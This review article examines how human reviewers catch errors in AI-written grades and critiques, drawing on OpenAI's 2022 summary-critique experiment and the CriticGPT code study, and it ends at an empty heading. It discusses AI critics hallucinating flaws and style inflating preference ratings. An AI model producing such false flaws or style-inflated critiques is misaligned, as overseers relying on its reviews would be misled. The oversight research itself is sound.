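# How well people catch errors when they review AI grades, itemized and holistic

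## What a reviewer of AI grades has to catch, and how success is measured

AI grading means using an AI system, usually a large language model, to judge the quality of a piece of work, such as a student's essay, a program, a summary, or another AI model's answer. Universities are considering it because marking takes so much staff time, and AI developers already depend on it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes how language models decide whether an answer meets each criterion of a rubric (a list of things the answer should do), and how developers use those decisions to score benchmarks and train new models.

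AI grades contain mistakes. A team led by the University of Cambridge had three frontier models mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The models put only about half of the essays in the same degree class as the examiners did, and tended to mark strong essays down and weak ones up, according to 张's *AI与人* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The team concluded that a person must always set the final grade. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) covers research in which the AI marks were higher than the human ones.

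The usual safeguard is a human reviewer who checks the AI's grade and may change it. A holistic grade is a single score or preference for the whole work, while an itemized grade consists of separate claims or verdicts that the reviewer can check one by one. Which form lets a reviewer catch more errors depends partly on what counts as an error, and studies differ on that more than is apparent from their headline numbers.

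### One essay, two grades

Suppose a student writes a one-page essay arguing that a town should close its main street to cars. An AI grader gives it 7 out of 10. On a second run, the grader uses a rubric of ten one-point criteria and gives a verdict on each.

| Criterion | AI verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | met | met |
| Gives at least two reasons | met | met |
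| Cites at least two sources | **met** | **not met** |
| Quotes accurately | met | met |
| Answers an objection | **not met** | **met** |
| Stays on the topic | met | met |
| Explains who would pay | not met | not met |
| Uses paragraphs | met | met |
| Ends with a conclusion | met | met |
| Keeps to the word limit | not met | not met |

The verdicts add up to 7, which matches the single score and is the correct total, but two of them are wrong. One gives the student a point for sources, although the essay cites only one, and the other denies a point for answering an objection, although the fourth paragraph does answer one. These errors cancel out, so a reviewer who sees only "7 out of 10", regrades the essay and also arrives at 7 has no reason to object.

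Totals also hide such differences in real grading. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) compares human and AI ratings of student responses on 103 criteria. AI performance varied between criteria, and summing the scores smoothed out that variation. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates scored Korean essays on 16 criteria, and the AI-written essays scored 18.35 points higher than the students' on a 100-point scale. A reader who saw only the total could assume the AI-written essays were better in every respect, because only the scores by criterion show where the lead came from.

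### Two review tasks

Researchers have given reviewers two tasks. One is to find flaws in the work with the help of an AI critique, which is a written list of possible flaws. OpenAI used this task in its 2022 experiment with model-written critiques of summaries. The other is to find errors in the AI's grade. For example, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had teachers revise a deliberately wrong score in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*.

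A reviewer can succeed at finding flaws in the essay but fail at catching the AI's errors, or the reverse. A reviewer who copies a perfect AI critique finds every flaw in the essay but catches no AI error, because there was none to catch. A reviewer who removes a false complaint from a critique corrects the AI without finding any flaw in the essay.

In one legal experiment, AI verdicts helped people find flaws in the work, but people's review of those verdicts did not improve accuracy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to judge whether debt-collection cases satisfied seven legal requirements. Some students saw an AI verdict on each requirement, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with quotations from the case file; others worked alone. One requirement was that the creditor not request more money than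 the original complaint had. Students with AI verdicts rejected 94% of the filings that broke this rule, against 61% for students without them, a large gain, though it rests on only 18 defective filings. But the assisted students' final decisions on this requirement were right 91% of the time, slightly less often than the AI's unreviewed verdicts, which were right 93% of the time.

On the other six requirements, the assisted students finished one to three percentage points above the AI alone, but the researchers did not find this pattern statistically significant. Assisted students were also 5.3 points more accurate on average than unassisted students. Much of that gain came from adopting AI verdicts that were already right, so the comparison with unassisted students alone doesn't show that people correct the AI well.

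### Which errors each format shows

An AI critique can contain hallucinated flaws and nitpicks, and it can miss real flaws. A hallucinated flaw is one that the work does not have, such as "the second paragraph misquotes the town's traffic count" when the quotation is exact. A nitpick is a complaint that is true but trivial. A reviewer can check both against the essay, because the critique states them. But if the essay lacks a second source and the critique doesn't mention it, the reviewer has to discover the gap by reading the essay as if there were no critique, and a long, competent-looking list of flaws may discourage that.

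A list of verdicts requires the grader to judge every criterion, so an overlooked flaw appears as a wrong "met" and an imagined flaw as a wrong "not met". In the essay above, the source count and the answered objection each have a row that the reviewer can test. But the list covers only the rubric's criteria. If the essay's central statistic is ten years out of date and no criterion concerns dates, all ten verdicts can be correct while a serious flaw goes unmentioned.

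A reviewer can't see either kind of error in a single score. The reviewer can only score the whole essay independently and compare the two scores, and opposite errors may already have canceled out in the AI's score.

An itemized grade can make errors visible enough to check, but reviewers don't necessarily catch more of them. People may skim ten rows of "met" as easily as they accept a 7. Researchers can count how many wrong verdicts a reviewer overturned, because each verdict is either right or wrong. Errors in a score are harder to count because they are a matter of distance, and it is unclear whether a 7 is an error when the best mark is 6.5. Goulas and colleagues measure how far the teacher's revised mark lies from the fair one, which is sensible for a score but does not convert into a share of errors caught. To compare the two formats on one scale, researchers also have to decide which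 scores count as wrong, such as any more than one point off, and the result may depend on the cutoff they choose.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and review time

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. These may be flaws in the work or errors in the grade, and a detection rate means little without knowing which. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct things that the reviewer marks as wrong, whether sound passages called flawed or correct verdicts overturned. An override is any change the reviewer makes to an AI verdict or score, so overrides include both good corrections and false alarms.

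A reviewer can achieve a high detection rate by objecting to everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with AI models as reviewers. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how elaborate that account was. The models rejected 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations at every level of elaboration, but as the accounts grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. A researcher who reported only detection would have called the reviewing nearly perfect in every version. The paper explains the result with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how much doubt the observer needs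 before objecting. The models had become more suspicious, but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. No people took part, so these rates do not transfer to human reviewers, but a human reviewer can also reach a high detection rate by rejecting correct work.

Measuring either rate requires knowing where the real errors are. One method is to plant errors, so that the researchers know what there is to find, and to mix in clean copies to measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes such a test of AI systems on scientific papers, with 45 copies containing planted errors and 15 clean ones in each of two fields. Clean copies can still contain errors that nobody planted, so the audit sorts complaints about them into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges of factual answers, whose apparent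 false alarms can be real errors that the researchers had not planted. Studies that don't check for such errors may overstate false alarms.

Review time is how long the check takes. It needs a unit, because twenty seconds per verdict is more than three minutes for a ten-criterion essay. It also needs a baseline, usually the time the same job takes without AI, and studies differ on whether AI saves time. Worledge and colleagues found that AI verdicts with quotations saved their law students 12.8 seconds per requirement, about 26%. Most of the larger savings came where students otherwise had to search many pages for one fact. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% longer to label texts for emotion from scratch than to correct an AI's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found no saving in an experiment with 410 annotators,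 who spent 54 seconds per passage unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

### Why agreement with the AI is a poor substitute

How often people accept the AI's grade is the easiest thing to record in a working review system, but it doesn't measure detection, false alarms or time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an example of ten yes-or-no decisions. The AI gets seven right, and the reviewer accepts seven of its ten recommendations, so agreement is 70%. The number of correct final decisions depends on which three recommendations the reviewer overrides: ten if all three were wrong, eight if two were, six if one was, and four if none were.

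In research on human-AI decisions, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) collects these definitions in a review of the field's measures. A figure for how often people agree with the AI does not separate the two errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately, which amounts to reporting a rate for each error.

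A second problem with agreement is that the AI's answer may have produced it. People who see a number or list first tend to shift their own judgment toward it, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators attached themes to quotations from community conversations. Of the labels GPT-4 proposed, 40% were also applied by a majority of annotators who had not seen its suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% by majorities of those who had. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure of labeling accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The task was subjective, so the unaided majority's labels can't be treated as the truth either, but agreement that people reach after seeing the AI's answer is not independent evidence that the answer was right.

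### What a review changes: 1,000 verdicts

In an invented example, an AI grader returns 1,000 verdicts, and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and overturns 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Each verdict is either "met" or "not met", so overturning it either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Reviewer overturns | Reviewer keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
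| AI verdict right | 45 | 855 | 900 |

After the review, 40 of the original 100 errors remain and the reviewer has added 45 new ones, for a total of 85. With a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewer has reduced errors by only 15%, because correct verdicts outnumbered wrong ones nine to one. The reviewer agreed with the AI on 89.5% of verdicts, and that rate would be the same whether the 105 overrides left 5 errors or 205.

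A review reduces the number of errors only if

detection rate × share of verdicts that are wrong > false-alarm rate × share of verdicts that are right.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. Dividing by 0.90 gives about 6.7%, the highest false-alarm rate a reviewer can have without creating more errors than they correct. At 8%, the reviewer would correct 60 errors and create 72 in every 1,000 grades.

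Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for AI models that revise answers, and shows that it gets stricter as the first answers improve. The correction rate has to be more than three times the damage rate when 75% of the first answers are right, and more than nineteen times when 95% are right. With the same two rates, the invented reviewer would fix 30 errors per 1,000 verdicts from a grader that is wrong only 5% of the time, but would create about 47. As AI graders improve, reviewers therefore have to be more careful or intervene less. In one of Reitich's measurements, a model shown another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems corrected 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones.

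The condition counts every wrong verdict as equally bad, which is not always appropriate. If a wrong "met" lets dangerous code through and a wrong "not met" wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time, a review that increases the number of errors could still be worth having. Readers can use the two rates, but not overall accuracy, to work out whether a review is worthwhile once they decide how much worse one error is than the other.

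Small error rates per verdict also add up within a single grade. If each of ten verdicts has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 65% of ten-criterion grades contain at least one wrong verdict. The review in the example lowers the error rate per verdict to 8.5%, which still leaves an error in about 59% of grades. Ten percent is not a pessimistic assumption, since the AI judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the human labels on 70% to 81% of met-or-unmet verdicts about chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

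The weaker assumption is that errors are independent. Rao and Callison-Burch point to halo effects, in which a grader's impression of one quality affects their judgment of the others, as a reason to have an AI judge each criterion separately. If errors clustered this way, the same number of them would fall in fewer grades, and more grades would be entirely correct. At the extreme, one essay in ten would have every verdict wrong. A reviewer who found one wrong verdict would then have good reason to distrust the other nine on that essay.

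## Model-written critiques of summaries: the 2022 OpenAI experiment

OpenAI ran what appears to be the first experiment on whether critiques written by a language model help people find flaws in a text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid contractors, called labelers, to list the flaws in short summaries. Some labelers worked alone, and others were given a list of AI critiques. Those with critiques to read listed about 50% more flaws.

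The experiment also tested whether people named the right flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call the work pioneering and say that most research on supervising AI measures only whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, not whether the judge can say what is wrong with it.

The experiment used old, GPT-3-style models that OpenAI had trained to imitate critiques by its own labelers. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, June 2022) describes them as no more capable than people at the task. AI critics have improved a great deal since. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested frontier models and commercial review tools on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and the best single system found 71. The seven errors that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

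### What the labelers did

Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. For each question, a model wrote one summary and a labeler wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. The labeler also wrote down what the flaw was.

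Six labelers who hadn't seen the text then reviewed the summaries. Two reviewed each version, one alone and one with help. They had to list as many different flaws as they could, give each a severity, and rate the whole summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible flaw at least 90% of the time.

Assisted labelers saw up to eight distinct model critiques, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, and they could see the estimates. Labelers could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, so assisted labelers always had some to choose from.

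Labelers in this experiment looked for flaws in the summaries, not for errors in an AI's grade. The experiment compared itemized help with no help, and no labeler saw an overall AI score, so it can't show whether a list works better than a score.

### More flaws in about the same time

The result for planted flaws is the clearest because the researchers knew which flaws were there. Labelers found them 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so if the two groups are independent, the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error. This is reasonable evidence that critiques helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

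The misleading version of the Azerbaijan summary said that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offenses by judges, which isn't in the article. The labeler working alone complained twice about missing duties but didn't mention the judges. The assisted labeler adopted a model critique that identified this error.

Most of the flaws that assisted labelers listed came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided labelers found. If they listed one and a half times as many flaws as unaided labelers, they must have written only about half as many themselves. The model may have already listed the flaws they would have found, or its list may have made them search less. The published results don't separate these explanations.

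The largest increase was in flaws that labelers marked as minor, although major and critical flaws also increased. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques were nitpicks.

Assistance hardly changed how long labelers took. In an earlier run, labelers working alone spent 6.27 minutes on a summary and listed 0.74 flaws. With four critiques they spent 5.82 minutes and listed 1.06, and with eight they spent 6.26 minutes and listed 1.31. In the main experiment, assisted labelers took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more. Each additional flaw was associated with about one additional minute.

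In an Alignment Forum commentary also called *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team says this control for time is not very satisfying. Labelers chose when to stop, so similar times don't show how much each group would find with a deadline, which most people have when they review grades.

### Lower ratings for the same summaries

The critiques also changed the holistic judgment. Labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries with critiques and in 54% without, and their average rating was lower with critiques (4.9 out of 7, versus 5.6 without). It is unclear whether unaided labelers had been too generous, because nobody had established the correct ratings or checked whether the flaws listed for these summaries were real. The critiques could have lowered ratings by revealing real flaws, or just by making the summaries look worse.

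Some published samples suggest that both happen. A labeler working alone gave a model's summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's duties 7 out of 7. The assisted labeler gave it 5, and complained only that the summary didn't call the Treasury the government's finance department. That complaint is arguably a nitpick, but it may not explain the lower score, since the two labelers were different people.

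A labeler's score can also be inconsistent with the errors they list. One misleading summary stated that soldiers had come for a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. The assisted labeler adopted the critique that pointed out this error, marked the error as critical, and still rated the summary 7 out of 7. The rating may have been a slip, but anyone who saw only the score would have thought the summary was perfect.

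### What a steady share of valid critiques hides

Saunders and colleagues checked whether labelers listed more flaws with help only because they accepted bad critiques. They had the writers of the misleading summaries judge whether each listed flaw was valid. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't, which the researchers describe as no appreciable decrease. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with it.

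A steady share of a longer list still means more invalid critiques. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the valid share gives the total, and the remainder is invalid:

| Misleading summaries | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| All critiques per summary (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
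| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

For every 100 summaries, assisted labelers would list about 34 more valid critiques and 16 more invalid ones than unassisted labelers.

The calculation assumes that the shares and the counts describe the same set of critiques, which the paper doesn't state. The totals are plausible, since they are close to the earlier run's 0.74 and 1.31. But the shares might exclude critiques that matched a planted flaw, because the researchers assumed those were valid. If so, and if one critique covered each flaw found, invalid critiques would rise from about 0.13 to 0.21 per summary. The increase is 60% to 70% in both cases, but these figures are rough because the paper gives no error margins for the shares.

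These results don't give a false-alarm rate, because an open-ended list has no fixed number of correct things that people could wrongly mark as errors. Every summary in the validity check contained a planted flaw, so the check can't measure how often critiques lead people to judge a sound summary to be flawed. The paper also doesn't report how many of the critiques shown to labelers were invalid, so it doesn't measure how well they rejected the model's mistakes.

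In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 416 raters on tasks such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe plans. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% when raters saw several candidate answers from an AI, each with a short rationale. But on the questions that the AI model got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Gains on the other questions nearly made up for this loss.

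### Who decided which critiques were valid

The people who judged validity had written the misleading summaries. Knowing the text and the planted flaw helped them recognize a correct answer, but it could also have made them too lenient. One misleading summary said that a man had moved into a silver bus, which the article didn't support. The unaided labeler wrote only that "the response misconstrues certain details of the text." A lenient judge who had the bus in mind might count that as finding the flaw. Leniency would favor the unaided group here, but it could also favor a vague model critique.

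The paper doesn't mention hiding from the judges which critiques came from assisted labelers. Hiding this would have been difficult, because assisted labelers mostly copied the model's wording and the judges, as OpenAI labelers, may have known its style. The model was also trained on critiques by the same pool of labelers, so it probably produced the kinds of complaints the judges considered valid. Outside readers might have accepted fewer of its critiques. Labelers agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared two critiques, so a single judge's opinion is a noisy measure.

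Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, used similar help but checked the resulting claims themselves. GPT-4 suggested possible errors in 96 AI-written summaries of short stories. Three freelance workers wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, then judged the summary. They caught 75% of the unfaithful summaries that the researchers classed as hard, compared with 37.5% for other freelancers who checked each sentence without AI help.

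The workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions passed only 58% of the faithful summaries. In one case all three suggestions were wrong, yet the workers accepted the claim that a character was not the victim of a curse, because the curse had technically been aimed at her father. There is no comparable false-alarm rate for the unaided workers, because the researchers treated every error those workers reported as real. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the share of valid critiques, which held steady in the OpenAI experiment, would also hold steady for sound summaries.

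The form of the help may also matter. OpenAI's labelers saw finished critiques that they could adopt with a click. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied what people saw when they checked facts in AI-written sentences. They reported results for sentences on which the AI was unsure. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's conclusion, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse than unaided people on sentences the AI got wrong.

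Saunders and colleagues tried adding supporting quotations to the critiques. The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute but didn't change the number of flaws they found. The paper doesn't report whether the quotations changed how many of those flaws were valid.

### The abandoned comparison of whole summaries

Saunders and colleagues had first tried a holistic task, in which labelers compared whole answers with the help of critiques. The critiques made the comparisons faster. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers dropped the task because observing an effect took much more effort and labeling. According to the Alignment Forum commentary, accuracy on overall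 evaluations is in some sense the clearest test of the critiques, but a clear signal would indeed have taken a huge amount of human time.

If critiques raised the share of correct comparisons from 75% to 78%, a study would need about 3,100 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, plus five reference judgments for every pair. Detecting a difference as large as 27% versus 45% would take only about 110 summaries per group. A reviewer may also find a real flaw and still prefer the same summary, so much of what critiques contribute doesn't show up in the final choice.

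The reference answers were also a problem, because unaided people miss flaws. If five people each independently noticed a planted flaw 27% of the time, a majority would notice it only about 13% of the time. An assisted labeler who spotted the flaw and changed their preference could then disagree with the reference and be marked wrong, even though the test was meant to detect that improvement. People might notice more flaws when they see two summaries together, but the bias is in the same direction.

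The weak result is therefore poor evidence that critiques fail to improve holistic judgments. It does show that people can list more flaws without measurably improving their overall verdicts. Saunders and colleagues wanted to move to harder tasks with more objective answers and suggested programming as one example. OpenAI took up programming in its CriticGPT study.

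## AI critiques of code: the CriticGPT study

CriticGPT is a model that OpenAI built from GPT-4 to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared critiques from paid programmers working alone, from CriticGPT alone, and from programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than programmers working alone. Programmers who edited its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false problems.

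As in the 2022 experiment on summaries, the errors people had to find were in the work itself, the AI's help came as a list, and nobody saw an overall AI score. But this study also shows what happens to an AI's mistakes when a person edits its critiques, because raters checked for hallucinated bugs and nitpicks in both CriticGPT's own critiques and the human-edited versions.

### What a critique of code looks like

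CriticGPT takes a programming question and an answer, then returns quotations from the code with a comment on each. In one published example, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT's comment was that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. The comment was correct, because the path "/safedir_old/list.txt" also begins with "/safedir" but leads to a different folder.

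In the same critique, CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated how severe these issues were. A reviewer should keep the critique's first comment and delete or soften the rest.

Telling good comments from bad can be harder than that. In another example, a short encryption program has two critical comments. The paper states that at least one is hallucinated but doesn't identify which. One comment warns that the program discards a tag that would reveal whether someone had altered the message, and the code does discard it. The other recommends importing a software library under a different name. That one is probably the hallucination, but a programmer would have to know the library or look it up to confirm that.

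### Where the bugs came from

For the first of two test sets, contractors took short, mostly Python answers from ChatGPT's training data, edited the code to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. In the paper's example, the original code creates several separate empty lists, while the altered code creates one list and refers to it several times, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them.

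OpenAI also gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find. This put the AI critics at a disadvantage against people, because the contractors had favored bugs that an AI tended to miss. However, CriticGPT was trained mostly on examples from the same procedure.

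The second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a contractor had already noticed. These bugs were more natural, but they were less severe on average and easier to spot. The set left out natural bugs that people overlook, the ones reviewers most need help with.

Every program in both sets had a known bug, so the study can't show how often CriticGPT would lead a reviewer to reject a correct program. The 2022 experiment had the same limitation.

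### How raters scored the critiques

Raters came from the same pool of contractors. They saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written each one, and they had the description of the known bug in front of them. Nobody rated their own critique. Raters answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7, along with one about how concise the critique was:

| Question about the critique | 1 | 7 |
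|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How good is it compared with the others? | worst | best |

Critiques are judged only on whether they contain at least one "fake problem", meaning a hallucinated flaw, so one false claim counts the same as five. This puts longer critiques at a disadvantage. If each comment has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others and regardless of who wrote it, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a false claim, and one with four has a 34% chance. CriticGPT averaged about four comments in its usual setting, and people working alone wrote fewer, so length could explain part of the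 difference in how often their critiques contained fake problems.

Raters agreed with each other much more about whether a critique included the known bug than about nitpicks or missed problems. When they compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, with no description of a bug, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed more when the code had a planted bug that they knew about.

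The results on known bugs are therefore more reliable than those on hallucinations and nitpicks. Random disagreement among raters would tend to shrink the measured differences between groups. Mistakes that most raters share are more worrying because they could favor one group. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to judge obscure claims, and they could mistake a false comment about an unfamiliar library for expert advice.

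### Contractors with and without CriticGPT

The contractors who wrote critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. They could also decline tasks but declined only 4%, mostly because the task wasn't in English or was broken.

Even so, both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than these contractors did. After looking through the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge (for example, of particular Python libraries), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also say that some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors were typical of those OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so the result doesn't set a limit on what expert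 reviewers can do.

Contractors who had AI help started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They left many comments unchanged and deleted many others, but edited them less often and seldom added their own. The paper doesn't report review times separately for contractors with AI help, so it doesn't show whether the pre-filled comments made reviewing faster or slower.

The paper presents the main comparison as bar charts, which show this pattern:

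| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of severe problems | Hallucinated flaws and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | lowest | fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | higher | most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | about the same as CriticGPT | in between |

The reviewers removed some of CriticGPT's bad comments but added few of their own, so most bugs that CriticGPT missed probably went unreported. They also let some false claims through, since their critiques contained more false claims than critiques by people working alone. In a separate experiment with 29 developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviews that began from an AI review listed more issues but not more of the planted ones.

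Estimates of how well people and AI could do together often skip this step. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code went into a project and on bugs that people found only afterwards. The two groups count equally, so human reviewers score 50%, having caught all of the first group and none of the second. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second in its top five findings, an average of 71.9%. The paper's estimate for humans and AI together, 82.1%, is the average of 100% and 64.2%.

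That calculation assumes that people would still find everything they found alone and also accept every correct AI finding. When McAleese and colleagues had people work from an AI's list, the resulting critiques were no more thorough than the AI's own.

### What the 60% figure means

The most widely quoted result of the CriticGPT study is a preference rate. It tells how often raters gave one critique a better overall rating than another, and 50% would mean no difference. These are the rates for ChatGPT's natural bugs:

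| Comparison | First critique preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over contractors alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT over contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

A 69% interval extends only about one standard error on each side. The usual 95% interval for contractors with CriticGPT would run from about 56% to 65%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.4-point difference between the first two rows is too small to show that raters liked CriticGPT's own critiques better than the edited ones.

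Raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Those bugs were harder for people to find and resembled CriticGPT's training examples.

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time." It later explains that "outperform" means a second trainer preferred their critiques. Some journalists misread the figure as a 60% improvement. Heise's *CriticGPT* reports that people who use the model perform 60 percent better, and later calls this an improvement in "error avoidance". D'Cruze (2024), in *OpenAI introduces CriticGPT, an AI tool that helps coders identify bugs*, writes that CriticGPT improved code review outcomes by 60%.

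If contractors alone found 40 of 100 bugs, a 60% improvement would bring them to 64. A 60% preference rate doesn't imply such an increase. The paper's Elo scores, which summarize these comparisons, count a tie as half a win. If the preference rates do too, a critique could reach 60% by being slightly better in one in five comparisons and tying in the rest, or by winning 60% of comparisons by a wide margin and losing the rest.

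Raters also considered style and general usefulness, and McAleese and colleagues warn that style can inflate preference rates. CriticGPT's training may have added to this effect, because it rewarded the model for critiques that contractors from the same pool would rate highly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes the result more accurately than the press did, calling it "a preference or a per-critique comparison."

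### Catching more by claiming more

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Across the models McAleese and colleagues studied, those that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more of the known ones.

They used a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to control the balance. It relies on a reward model, a second AI model that OpenAI trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique. The search has four steps:

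1. Make the critic start a comment by quoting part of the code, and generate four versions of the critique.
2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make the critic add another comment to each, again in four versions, and repeat until there have been four rounds.
4. Out of all 28 critiques generated along the way, choose the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

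Changing the length bonus can change which critique wins. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one wins 1.5 to 1.4.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five comments. Longer critiques covered more of the severe problems but also contained more false or trivial comments. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. The researchers used the four-comment setting for most of their results, but they don't know which setting would most help people who grade answers.

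The same settings help show whether contractors deleted the right comments. Deleting comments at random would also have left fewer critiques with a false claim, but it would have removed reports of real bugs too, much like choosing a shorter critique from CriticGPT. On natural bugs, the contractors' edited critiques had fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT's critiques of similar thoroughness. In signal detection terms, the contractors could tell good comments from bad ones to some extent. This is the study's best evidence that people can correct an itemized AI critique, although it rests on the questions that raters agreed about least.

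AI critics have become much better at finding bugs since 2024, but false alarms remain a problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes Mahmud's test of twelve current models, which reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate when choosing among these models.

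When OpenAI built a code reviewer for everyday use, it settled for catching slightly fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people will bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want comments with a high value of

chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm.

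Suppose a correct comment saves a programmer 30 minutes, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is worth showing only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If fixing a nitpick saves just 5 minutes, showing the comment saves no time overall, even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from AI critics that only help train other models, where no person has to check each comment.

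### Flaws behind a good overall grade

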